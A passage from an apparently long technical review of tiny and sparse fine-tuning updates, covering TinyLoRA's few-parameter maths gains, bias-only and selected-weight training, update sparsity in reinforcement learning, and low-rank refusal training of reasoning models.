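| TinyLoRA, u = 1, separate v | 1 | 32 |
| TinyLoRA, u = 1, one v for all | 1 | 1 |

The number 13 probably comes from tying. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices each, or 196 matrices. If each group of 16 matrices shares one parameter, there are twelve full groups and one group of four, which gives 13 parameters. The same rule gives 16 parameters for the 252 matrices of Qwen2.5-3B, which matches the smallest update that Morris and colleagues list for that model.

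### The 13-parameter result

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 7,500 problems of GSM8K. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward, four sampled answers per problem and three passes through the data. They tried seven learning rates at each update size, averaged the results over three random seeds and kept the best rate. They also ran supervised fine-tuning at each size. Before this training, the model scored 76%.

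| Trainable parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Even one trained number raised the score by about 4 points under reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million parameters.

Thirteen numbers in bfloat16 take 26 bytes, or 208 bits, which is small enough to limit memorisation, unlike the millions of parameters in rank-1 LoRA. Even if every bit were usable, the update could hold only about 31 of the two-digit codes that Tan and colleagues planted in their training data. The GRPO run sampled about 90,000 answers, and their rewards could provide up to one bit each, far more than the update can store. Under Zhu and colleagues' bound, a 208-bit update trained on 7,500 prompts does at most about 10 percentage points worse on new problems than on its training problems, at 95% confidence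 and assuming many sampled answers per prompt. The bound holds only if the pretrained model had not already seen the training problems.

### Two baselines for the same model

Morris and colleagues also trained on 8,523 harder problems and tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems. In this second experiment, training 13 parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's GSM8K score from a baseline of 88.2% to 91.8%. The score after training is nearly the same in both experiments, but the improvement is 15 points in the first and 3.6 in the second.

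| Trainable parameters | GSM8K | MATH500 | Average of six tests | Share of full fine-tuning's gain in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 40.3 | 0% |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 50.1 | 66% |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 53.2 | 87% |
| 392 | 92.2 | 77.0 | 54.4 | 95% |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 78.0 | 54.6 | 96% |
| 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 55.2 | 100% |

Morris and colleagues don't explain the two baselines. They state that the first and last rows come from SimpleRL-Zoo, an earlier study by Zeng and colleagues, so the second baseline isn't their own measurement, and the prompts and grading may have differed. Their own scores for untrained models seem to be lower in general. SimpleRL-Zoo's figure for the 3B model is 76.0%, but in one of Morris and colleagues' experiments, the model gained more than 10 points to reach 70%, so it started below 60%. A mix-up is also possible, because the 7B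 model's stated baseline of 76% matches SimpleRL-Zoo's figure for the 3B model. If a strict grader rejects correct answers in the wrong format, part of the 15-point gain came from learning the format.

More seriously, the comparison may mix two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) reports that SimpleRL-Zoo trained base models, meaning models without instruction tuning. The baseline of 40.3 may therefore belong to the base version, while the rows from 13 to 100,352 parameters belong to the Instruct version. If so, some of the apparent gain existed before any training with TinyLoRA. Kulkarni and colleagues tested both versions the same way and found that the Instruct version had little left to gain. Even ordinary LoRA raised its MATH500 score by only 2.9 points, against 28.5 for the base version.

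The six-test average also gives small tests a lot of weight. AIME24 and AMC23, two competition sets with 30 and 40 problems, account for over half of the rise from 40.3 to 53.2. On the mathematics version of the 7B model, training 196 parameters achieved only about 29% of full fine-tuning's gain and slightly lowered the MATH500 score. The 87% figure is therefore a poor guide to what 196 parameters achieve in general.

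### Where the few parameters should go

To find the best design, Morris and colleagues ran further tests on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Raising the frozen rank from 1 to 2 helped a little, but higher ranks made the results worse, even though they add singular directions without changing the number of trained parameters. They suggest that a larger frozen part makes the short vector v harder to optimise, and they used rank 2 in their main experiments.

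Sharing v between matrices at similar depth, regardless of type, worked better than sharing it between nearby matrices of the same type, such as the query matrices of neighbouring layers. Giving the query matrices their own vector had no benefit.

For a fixed number of parameters, giving each matrix its own number worked better than sharing a longer vector more widely. The 3B model has 252 matrices, so a developer training 252 parameters could use one number per matrix or a shared vector of length four for each group of four matrices. Based on these results, one number per matrix is the better choice, and tying makes sense only when there are fewer parameters than matrices. ShareLoRA's results are loosely consistent with this, since sharing both factors reduced accuracy more than sharing one. But that comparison also changed the total number of parameters, so it doesn't isolate the effect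 of sharing.

For the same number of bytes, fewer parameters in a 32-bit format worked better than more parameters in a 16-bit format. This may be because a 16-bit format rounds away small training updates, which would matter more when each parameter affects a whole group of matrices.

### Why supervised fine-tuning does worse

Morris and colleagues attribute the gap between the two methods to their training signals, since supervised fine-tuning also trains the model to reproduce incidental wording. Under reinforcement learning, features that lead to right answers add up over many sampled answers and the rest cancel out, so a small update can use all its capacity for the task.

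It is hard to say how badly supervised fine-tuning did because the baseline is uncertain. A score of 83% is seven points better than a baseline of 76%, but worse than one of 88.2%. If the higher baseline is correct, training on GSM8K's solutions hurt performance, perhaps because it replaced the model's method of solving problems with a less suitable one.

Results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that the amount of information in the signal isn't the whole explanation. They trained small TinyLoRA updates, with vectors of length 16, by on-policy distillation. The model writes its own answer, and a copy of the same model with a larger trained update supplies a target for every token. These targets give much more information per answer than a single reward. Yet in mathematics, distillation produced training rewards about 10% higher than direct reinforcement learning with TinyLoRA for the same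 number of steps. Leaving the distillation out lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 15% on average.

On-policy distillation and reinforcement learning both train on answers the model wrote itself, whereas GSM8K's solutions come from elsewhere. This difference may matter more than the number of bits in each training signal. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training on the model's own outputs could behave differently. Supervised fine-tuning of 13 parameters on the model's own correct answers would test this directly.

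However, Zhu and colleagues' updates contained more than 13 numbers. Even after they rounded each number to about 2.3 bits, the penalties in their bounds imply updates of several thousand bits in most domains. On-policy distillation may work less well at the smallest update sizes.

### Existing ability or new ability

An update of 208 bits can't contain a method for solving arithmetic problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge to solve them and that training mostly changes its style, for instance by lengthening its solutions. In their runs on the harder problems, larger updates generally produced longer answers and higher rewards.

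The most thorough independent test supports part of this. Kulkarni and colleagues trained ten models from four families, with eight random seeds for each of the smallest updates. They used TinyLoRA with one v for all matrices. On the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO gave these gains on MATH500:

| Trainable parameters | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 6.9 |
| 256 | 16.9 |
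| 81 million (LoRA, rank 32) | 28.5 |

So training a few parameters helps a model with much to gain, but training 256 achieved only about 59% of what LoRA did. Training two parameters gave a smaller gain than training one, which shows how much depends on the random directions and the optimiser.

So few numbers can be tuned without gradients. Kulkarni and colleagues also tried Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores of the settings tried so far and uses it to choose the next one. They scored each setting by the share of 256 training problems the model solved. On the same base model, Bayesian optimisation raised the gains with one, two and four numbers to 5.8, 7.1 and 10.3 points. GRPO had therefore not found the best settings at these sizes, and its results understate what a tiny update can do. With 64 or 256 numbers, Bayesian optimisation became unreliable and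 GRPO did better.

The search also needed little feedback. After about 2,000 sampled answers, it had passed the accuracy that GRPO reached after a typical run of 101,000. It finished 2.6 points above the original models on GSM8K and 1.6 on MATH500. These results are for one to four numbers, averaged over four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with each model always picking its most likely token. So few right-or-wrong results can show which way to adjust what a model already does, but they can hardly teach it new mathematics.

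Part of the gain in other comparisons may have an even simpler explanation, which is that the update makes the model more certain of its first choices. The MATH500 gains in the table come from answers sampled with some randomness, so a tiny update that did only this would raise the scores, much as sampling with less randomness would. Comparing the trained model with the original at several levels of randomness would show how much of the improvement this explains.

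### Qwen and Llama

The results depend heavily on the model family. Morris and colleagues reached 94.7% on GSM8K by training only 13 parameters of Qwen3-8B. The Llama model they tested reached 85% with 500 trained parameters and barely improved with fewer than five. In general, Llama needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen for the same score. With 100, Llama's 3B model scored 60% and Qwen's scored 74%.

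Kulkarni and colleagues found a sharper difference with up to four parameters. Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B gained at most 1.9 points. Their limit of 1,024 tokens per answer may have contributed to these small gains, because a model can't benefit much from writing longer solutions if the limit cuts them off. Morris and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 tokens on GSM8K. But Qwen still improved under the 1,024-token limit.

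One explanation is that Qwen saw similar problems during pretraining. Morris and colleagues raise this possibility and cite research on contaminated test data. If a model has partly memorised problems, a small change may be enough to make it recall the solutions. All six test sets existed before Qwen2.5 came out, so gains on the competition problems don't rule this out. Pretraining could instead have taught Qwen a way of reasoning that a small update can bring out. Tests on problems written after a model's release would help distinguish between these explanations.

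Llama improved with a few hundred parameters, which is more consistent with its ability being hard to reach than with its being missing. Its strongest singular directions may be less related to mathematical reasoning than Qwen's, or it may need several separate changes where Qwen needs one. Neither study tests these explanations.

Two public implementations add little evidence. RobotSail's *TinyLoRA* reports that Mistral-7B scored 53.6% on GSM8K after 14,336 parameters were trained on another mathematics dataset, up from about 0%. The baseline was probably near zero because, before training, the model didn't give its answers in the expected form. Krishnamachari's *TinyLoRA Public Research Pack* provides code for repeating the 13-parameter experiment with a simplified form of reinforcement learning, but reports no accuracy.

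Morris and colleagues limit their conclusions to mathematics. Zhu and colleagues extend TinyLoRA to programming, general knowledge and database queries, where small updates also kept most of the performance of larger ones. However, a program can check the answers to all these tasks, and Zhu and colleagues used only Qwen models. It remains unknown whether training a few parameters can improve a model's writing or its judgement in a conversation.

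### No test of refusals

None of these TinyLoRA studies reports how often a model refused harmful requests before and after training. Training so few parameters doesn't guarantee that refusals stay the same, because a single parameter can change all 196 matrices at once, along the directions in which they respond most strongly. Morris and colleagues also used no KL penalty on GSM8K, so their training didn't directly discourage the model from departing from its original behaviour.

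If tiny updates mainly make existing abilities easier to use, they might also bring out behaviour that safety training had suppressed, since a safety-trained model usually still has the knowledge to answer many of the requests it refuses. It is unknown whether training a few parameters on mathematics would have this effect, but it would be easy to test. If only one parameter were trained, an evaluator could set it to a range of values and measure at each one how many harmful requests the model answers, how many harmless ones it refuses and how many mathematics problems it solves.

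## Changing only biases or selected weights

Unlike TinyLoRA, a sparse update leaves most weights unchanged. The developer chooses which weights may change, either by a fixed rule that ignores the data or by measuring which weights matter for the task.

### Training only the biases

Many networks add a trained vector b, called the bias, after each matrix multiplication, so the output is y = Wx + b. The bias has one number for each output and shifts that output by the same amount for every input. A layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 4,096 biases, half as many numbers as a rank-1 LoRA update to that matrix.

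*BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) trains only BERT's biases and the classification head, and freezes everything else. The biases make up 0.09% of the parameters in BERT-Base and 0.08% in BERT-Large. Each bias adds a constant, but its effect on the model's answer can depend on the input. For example, an MLP module reduces negative hidden values to nearly zero, so raising a bias can push a value above zero for some inputs and make almost no difference for others.

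The bias added to the key vectors in attention did not change. Each position compares its query vector with the key vectors of the other positions to produce scores. Because the bias adds the same vector to every key, it shifts all the scores for a given query equally, and the normalisation that follows cancels the shift.

The table shows validation scores for BERT-Base on GLUE, where each task has its own measure. The last column gives scores from training the same number of weights, picked at random from the whole model.

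| Task | Training examples | Full fine-tuning | Biases only | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 70.5 | 72.3 | 62.9 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 89.0 | 90.4 | 84.3 |
| STS-B | 7,000 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 87.2 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 56.4 | 58.8 | 54.1 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 92.0 | 92.1 | 90.5 |
| QNLI | 105,000 | 90.7 | 90.2 | 87.8 |
| QQP | 364,000 | 87.1 | 84.0 | 82.4 |
| MNLI | 393,000 | 83.5 | 81.4 | 78.3 |

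Training only the biases did better than full fine-tuning on the four smallest datasets and worse on the three largest. These datasets differ in more than size, so Ben-Zaken and colleagues also compared the two methods on small and large subsets of a single question-answering dataset, SQuAD. Bias training again did better on the small subsets and worse on the large ones.

However, the advantage of bias training on small datasets may not be real. With BERT-Large, it averaged one point more than full fine-tuning on the four smallest validation sets. On the test sets it averaged 76.5, while two earlier studies had reached 76.6 and 76.9 with full fine-tuning. It's safer to conclude that bias training roughly matches full fine-tuning on a few thousand examples. Its training and test scores were also closer together than those of full fine-tuning, but that is partly because full fine-tuning fitted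 almost all the training examples.

Training randomly chosen weights did clearly worse than training biases on every task. In a matrix with 768 columns, 0.09% of the weights averages less than one per row, so many outputs have no trainable weight, whereas every output has a bias.

Training only the biases doesn't carry over directly to many current language models, because their layers have few or no biases. Llama 3 has none. Qwen2.5 has them only for the queries, keys and values in attention, which gives the 7B model about 129,000, or 0.002% of its parameters. In BERT-Base, training only the query biases gave an average score of 76.6, compared with 80.0 for one set of MLP biases and 82.4 for all biases, so Qwen2.5 lacks some of the more useful biases.

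A developer could add biases, starting at zero, to a model that has none. For Llama-3.1-8B, this would add about 1.4 million parameters, roughly half as many as a rank-1 LoRA update to every matrix. But software can't merge biases into the existing matrices as it can a LoRA update. BERT's results on classification tasks are also weak evidence of how well this would work for generating text.

### Choosing weights by importance

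A developer can instead use the small dataset itself to choose the weights:

1. Run the original model on the training examples and compute the gradient of the loss for each weight.
2. Turn each weight's gradients into an importance score.
3. Set the mask to one for the k weights with the highest scores and to zero for all others.
4. Train with the mask, applying it to weight decay as well as to the gradient, because weight decay would otherwise shrink the frozen weights.

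If g_ij is the gradient for weight i on example j, two common scores over n examples are

$$s_i = \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_j g_{ij}\right| \qquad\text{and}\qquad F_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j g_{ij}^2$$

The score s_i is the size of the average gradient. Changing a weight slightly changes the loss by about its gradient times the change, so the weights with the largest s_i offer the fastest initial improvement. F_i estimates the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to the weight. (Strictly, Fisher information uses answers drawn from the model's own probabilities, but many methods use the answers in the dataset.)

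The two scores can rank weights differently. If two examples have gradients of +3 and −3 for one weight, s is 0 and the Fisher score F is 9. If both have gradients of +1 for another weight, s and F are both 1. F ranks the first weight higher, although changing it in either direction would help one example and hurt the other. A high Fisher score can also be a reason to freeze a weight, as in methods that protect weights important for safety behaviour.

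With few examples, both scores are noisy. Suppose 10,000 of the 16.8 million weights in the example matrix matter for a task. Their true average gradient is 0.2 times the variation between examples, and all the other weights have a true average of zero. If the noise is normally distributed and independent, choosing the 10,000 weights with the highest s gives these results:

| Examples used for scoring | Useful weights among the 10,000 chosen |
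|---|---|
| 100 | about 7% |
| 400 | about 62% |
| 1,600 | over 99% |

With 100 examples, the useful weights typically score two standard errors above zero. But there are so many useless weights that more than 9,000 of them score above 3.4 standard errors by chance. Fisher scores have the further problem that squaring the gradients gives unusual examples a lot of influence. If one example in 200 has a gradient 20 times as large as the others, it contributes two thirds of the score.

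Selection can therefore overfit before training starts. If a weight scores highly by chance because it happens to help with these particular examples, training it fits their quirks. The choice of weights also contains information about the data. Recording which 0.1% of the entries in the example matrix were chosen takes about 11 bits per chosen entry, more than the 2 to 4 bits that training typically stores in a parameter. A generalisation bound has to count these bits, though it doesn't have to count the random seed used to generate a projection.

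The scores used to select weights must come only from training examples. If a developer scores the weights on all 500 examples and then holds out 100, the held-out examples have already influenced which weights are updated. In cross-validation, each fold needs its own mask, computed from that fold's training examples.

### Joint parameter selection

Another way to reduce this kind of overfitting is to update only weights that matter in several different parts of the data. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection*, tried this on image classifiers that must handle kinds of pictures missing from their training data. One of their datasets, PACS, has photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. They trained on three of these domains and tested on the fourth, repeating this with each domain as the test.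 The model was an image transformer with 86 million parameters from CLIP, which OpenAI had pretrained on captioned images.

The method considers only the first matrix of each MLP module, usually in the last eight of the model's twelve layers. It computes gradients on a few hundred to 1,600 training images and, for each training domain separately, marks a fixed share of the weights, choosing those with the largest gradients. It keeps only the weights marked in every domain, then drops those whose gradients vary more than average between domains, since training on different domains would move these weights in different directions. The selection stays fixed during training.

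The table compares accuracy on unseen domains. VLCS has five classes of photos from four sources, and OfficeHome has 65 classes of everyday objects in four styles. PEGO is a LoRA-based method for the same problem.

| Method | Trainable parameters | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 86 million | 93.7 | 82.7 | 78.5 |
| LoRA | 150,000–300,000 | 96.0 | 82.7 | 83.4 |
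| PEGO | 290,000–580,000 | 96.5 | 83.2 | 84.2 |
| Joint parameter selection | 500–4,700 | 96.4 | 83.7 | 84.5 |

Joint selection also beat full fine-tuning on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife camera photos (59.2 vs. 52.3), and on DomainNet, which has 345 classes in six styles (58.7 vs. 53.8).

The small number of trainable parameters explains only part of this improvement. SAGM, a method that looks for solutions where the loss also stays low for nearby weights, changed all 86 million parameters and still reached 83.4 on OfficeHome. Pan and colleagues also chose the best-scoring number of layers for each dataset, which could account for the lead over PEGO. Their parameter counts exclude the classification head, which would probably have tens of thousands of parameters for 65 classes.

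A few thousand weights were not always enough. On TerraIncognita, where the gain was largest, the best setting marked 20% of the candidate weights in each domain, or about 3.8 million weights per domain across eight layers, before the method drops any.

The selection finds weights that the domains share. On OfficeHome, each domain's list contained about 1,900 of the 18.9 million candidate weights. Three random lists of that length would almost never share any weights, but these shared about 500 even after the last filter. However, the chosen weights lie mostly along a few rows and columns of each matrix. A weight's gradient is an input value times an output error, so one large input raises the gradients of a whole column. Some of the chosen weights may therefore have large gradients on almost any image, whether or not they matter for the task.

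In tests on OfficeHome, requiring agreement between domains worked better than summing the gradients from all domains, and dropping the weights with inconsistent gradients helped a little more. Accuracy also generally improved as the share of weights marked, ρ, fell to 0.01%. Pan and colleagues offer a generalisation bound to explain why sparse updates help, but ρ affects the bound mainly through the term 2(1 − ρ). Reducing ρ from 1% to 0.01% changes that term only from 1.98 to 1.9998, so the bound can't explain the improvement over that range.

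### Sparsity that nobody imposed

Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can leave most weights unchanged even without a mask. Less than a third of the weights changed, and these were spread in similar proportions across nearly all the matrices. Their experiments included DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and PRIME, which also rewards intermediate steps. When they retrained only the weights that had changed, 94.0% of all weights matched the fully trained model with DPO and 90.5% with PRIME, and average test scores were 1.6 and 2.4 points higher. They needed a complete run to make the mask, so the result doesn't show how to choose the weights in advance. With a different random seed, about 60% of the changed weights were the same, compared with 37% expected by chance.

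The sparsity may come from training on answers the model would be likely to write itself. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on less familiar answers left only about 7% unchanged. So the source of the answers seems to matter more than whether the method is reinforcement learning.

Later work disputes the reported share of unchanged weights. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. A weight of 0.001 can therefore move to the next bfloat16 value, a change of about 0.000008, and still be counted as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* corrected for this and found a lower share of unchanged weights in recent models.

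Even with an exact comparison, rounding hides small changes. At a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical of reinforcement learning, the Adam optimiser moves a weight by about that much per step. A weight of 0.01 has to move by about 0.00004 before its bfloat16 value changes, which takes roughly 13 steps in the same direction. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* reports that about 99% of gradients were nonzero, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 weights stayed the same from one step to the next. *SparseRL-Sync* reports even more unchanged weights with 8-bit numbers, which are coarser than bfloat16.

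When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in 32-bit numbers, the model performed just as well and the sparsity disappeared. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) describes early runs on small models stored in bfloat16, in which 77 to 98% of the weights never changed. Its experiments used supervised training, training on plain text, and DPO, but no reinforcement learning from sampled answers.

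*The Path Not Taken* agrees that rounding makes updates look sparser but argues that it isn't the only cause. Five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model changed many of the same weights, despite using different data and methods. In one layer, 55 to 60% of the weights changed in either of two runs were changed in both, compared with 37 to 47% expected by chance. When the researchers rotated the weights of some layers without changing what the model computes, the overlap in those layers fell to the chance level.

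They conclude that reinforcement learning avoids the weights that contribute most to a matrix's strongest directions. Their measurements can't fully separate this effect from rounding, because those weights also tend to be large, and large weights need larger changes before their stored values move. Rounding probably accounts for most of the unchanged weights, and the pretrained model influences which weights visibly change.

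The claim that the updates have nearly full rank also needs careful interpretation, because random noise has nearly full rank too. Altaf used stable rank to compare the updates with noise. Stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value. It is 1 if the update has only one direction, and it equals the ordinary rank if all its directions are equally strong.

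| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Directions at least 1% as strong as the strongest | Stable rank, share of maximum | Squared size in the strongest direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised update | 97.3% | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| Random noise | 99.6% | 43.6% | 0.6% |

A simple count of directions makes the update look almost like noise, but its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise because it has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. Altaf found the same pattern in 13 pairs of published models. One pair was a model before and after reinforcement learning, and rounding may have produced much of the tail in that case. An update can therefore be nearly full rank even if the task doesn't need thousands of directions.

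Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that changing fewer weights may explain why reinforcement learning preserves earlier abilities better than supervised training. Results from Shenfeld and colleagues count against this. In a small image-classification experiment, the KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34 to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. With language models, the KL divergence explained 71%. A count of unchanged weights is therefore poor evidence that a model has kept its old behaviour, including its refusals.

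### Sparse and low-rank updates of equal size

With 8,192 trainable numbers, a sparse update to the example matrix can change two weights in each row, while a rank-1 update changes every weight but must be the product of one column and one row. If a task needs such a product, and all the numbers in the column and row have the same magnitude, any 8,192 entries account for only 0.05% of the sum of its squared entries, so a sparse update would approximate it very poorly. If the task instead requires scaling each of 4,096 numbers by the same small amount, changing the diagonal is enough, and the best rank-1 update captures only 0.02% of that change by the same measure.

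Real updates fall between these extremes. Altaf's figures imply that the best rank-1 approximation of the supervised Qwen update would capture about 4% of its squared size in a typical matrix. But restricted training may find a different solution that works as well.

Few experiments on language models compare selected-weight updates with low-rank updates at equal parameter counts. Ben-Zaken and colleagues came close when they trained the same number of randomly chosen weights in BERT-Base in two arrangements. Training scattered weights gave an average score of 78.5, while training complete rows or columns, which gives a low-rank update, averaged 79.5. Most of the difference came from MRPC and RTE, and neither arrangement used weights chosen for the task.

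*The Path Not Taken* tested both kinds of restriction in reinforcement learning, but with very different numbers of parameters. A mask that allowed changes only to small weights and weights outside the strongest directions, about 70% of the total, came closest to full training. A mask that allowed changes only to the half of the weights that contribute most to the strongest directions did worst. Among low-rank methods, ordinary LoRA at ranks 8 to 64 did about as well as PiSSA, which starts from the matrix's strongest directions, and training with PiSSA often collapsed at high learning rates. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning should avoid the strongest directions. However, TinyLoRA trains along those directions and still improves mathematics scores, which complicates that advice.

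Sparse updates need extra storage because the file must record the position of each changed weight. A position among 16.8 million takes 24 bits, more than the 16 bits of the value itself. The sparse update therefore takes about 41 kilobytes, compared with 16 for the rank-1 update. Storing the gaps between positions and compressing them can reduce each position to about 12.4 bits and the whole update to 29 kilobytes. Positions don't need to be stored for biases or for masks generated from a random seed.

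Compression works well when many weights change. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* describes a system that sends only the changed weights of a 7-billion-parameter model after each training step. This reduces the transfer from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes, or about two bytes for each changed weight's position and value combined.

A sparse update may save little memory or time during training. The simplest implementation still computes the gradient for the whole matrix before applying the mask, whereas LoRA computes gradients only for its two small factors. When Pan and colleagues selected weights in all twelve layers, training used slightly less memory than full fine-tuning but took longer. Selecting weights in fewer layers reduced both memory and time, because the gradient computation could stop at the earliest selected layer.

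## Teaching reasoning models to refuse with a rank-1 update

Developers also fine-tune models to refuse harmful requests. This behavior is fairly simple to learn, and the main concern is how much the training damages the model's other abilities. The damage can be large for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Full fine-tuning on refusals left one such model worse at mathematics than it had been before its reasoning training. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA avoids most of this damage, even at rank 1.

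### The safety tax

Developers often train a language model to reason and then train it on safety data, because learning to reason tends to weaken its refusals. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of both steps on s1.1-32B, a reasoning model made from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. For the safety step, they fully fine-tuned the model for five passes over 1,000 harmful requests and compared two sets of answers. In DirectRefusal, every answer starts with the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the model thinks at length about each request before answering.

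| Stage of training | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |

The last column gives the share of 1,000 BeaverTails requests to which the model gave a harmful answer, as judged by a second model. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but the average of the three reasoning scores fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, lower than before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the average by only 7.1 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the requests.

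Huang and colleagues call this loss of reasoning ability the safety tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) later defined the tax formally as the drop in reasoning performance caused by safety training, which is zero if performance stays the same or rises.

Two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model each lost about 15 points on GPQA after training on DirectRefusal. One of them, a DeepSeek model, lost only 1 point after training on SafeChain instead. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because a related DeepSeek model wrote SafeChain's answers, so they resembled what the trained model would have written itself. Shenfeld and colleagues' findings on forgetting are consistent with this explanation, since familiar answers should require a smaller change in behaviour. The other model, LIMO-32B, lost 8 points after training on SafeChain and gave no fewer harmful answers.

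A reasoning model can still be safe. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 language and reasoning models, and the three safest were all reasoning models, two from OpenAI and one from Qwen. It also found that later training, including training on another model's answers, may weaken safety.

Part of the tax may come from refusals rather than lost ability. DirectRefusal contains only harmful requests, and a model trained on it may start to refuse chemistry questions or answer them with little reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that fully fine-tuned models often refused to write code in programming tests.

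The standard test program had hidden the problem. It started each answer for the model with a sentence announcing a working Python script, which pushed the model into writing one. The sentence also made the original reasoning models skip their thinking and score worse. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed the sentence and suspect it explains why SafeChain reported good programming scores after safety training.

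### LoRA on the same refusals

Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained three models on DirectRefusal. DeepSeek had made all three by training two Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and one Llama model, with 8 billion, on answers from its larger R1 reasoning model. The paper doesn't give the number of DirectRefusal examples used, though Huang and colleagues had used 1,000.

Full fine-tuning ran for five passes over the training data and LoRA for ten, both with a learning rate of 0.00005 and a weight decay of 0.0001. LoRA normally had rank 4 and adapted only the MLP matrices. After each pass, the researchers tested a saved copy of the model on the 310 StrongREJECT requests and on the mathematics, science and programming sets.

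They publish the scores only as plots, in which a safety score of 1 would mean that the judge found every answer safe.

The fully fine-tuned models became safe but lost much of their reasoning ability. With LoRA, the best copies of the 7B model matched or slightly beat the original on AIME and the programming tests, and did slightly worse on GPQA. Their safety score was about 0.03 lower than with full fine-tuning, a difference of roughly nine of the 310 requests. With LoRA, the 14B model became about as safe as with full fine-tuning, but had a small, persistent loss in reasoning. Tests on BeaverTails showed the same pattern.

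Choosing the best of ten copies by their test scores makes LoRA look somewhat better than it is. AIME has only 30 problems, so it can't reliably detect a small drop in accuracy. The safety test used one answer per request, and the model always picked its most likely next token. A model could pass this test and still occasionally give harmful answers when its answers are sampled with some randomness, as they usually are in practice.

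### How small the update can be

On the 14B model, Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared ranks 1, 4, 8 and 64. Reasoning scores fell very slightly between ranks 1 and 8, and rank 64 did noticeably worse on GPQA. The model was also less safe at rank 64 than at rank 4 or after full fine-tuning. They suspect that optimisation is harder at fairly high ranks. LoRA divides its update by the rank, which may have slowed learning at rank 64. That could explain the weaker safety but not the lower reasoning score.

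Adapting the attention matrices as well as the MLP matrices made no clear difference. Adapting only the up-projection, the MLP matrix that expands each vector to a larger width, was enough. Adapting only the middle 16 of the model's 48 layers did nearly as well as adapting all of them.

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) confirms the 48 layers but doesn't list the widths of the matrices in its table of model architectures. If the up-projection turns 5,120 numbers into 13,824, a rank-1 update to it has 18,944 parameters. In 16 layers that makes

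$$16 \times (5{,}120 + 13{,}824) = 303{,}104$$

or about 0.002% of the model. With the same widths, rank-4 LoRA on all three MLP matrices in every layer has 10.9 million parameters, 36 times as many.

Even the smallest of these updates probably has room to memorise the refusals. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store about 600,000 bits. If there are 1,000 refusals of 100 tokens each, at 1 bit per token, they contain about 100,000 bits. The real figure is lower because they all start with the same thought. So if a small update preserves reasoning, it is probably not because it can't store the training data.

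The comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning is also not entirely fair, because both used the same learning rate, 0.00005. LoRA usually works best at about ten times the rate of full fine-tuning, so this rate may have been too high for full fine-tuning, too low for LoRA, or both. Some of LoRA's advantage could therefore come from gentler training. It would be fairer to tune the rate for each method and compare the reasoning scores of equally safe copies.

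### Safety as a separate LoRA

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, used more suitable learning rates, 0.000001 for full fine-tuning and 0.00001 for LoRA. They had found that higher rates caused severe forgetting in full fine-tuning and that lower rates slowed learning with LoRA. Their rate for full fine-tuning was one-fiftieth of Xue and Mirzasoleiman's, but they worked with ordinary instruction-tuned models rather than reasoning models.

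Mou and colleagues trained models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts of 15 types, each with a safe answer that GPT-4 wrote and people corrected where necessary. They trained a LoRA update on this safety data alone, although developers usually mix in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities. For comparison, they ran full fine-tuning on the safety data alone and on a mixture with 12,000 ordinary instructions.

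The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, along with scores on MATH-500 and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

| Model and training | Successful attacks | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
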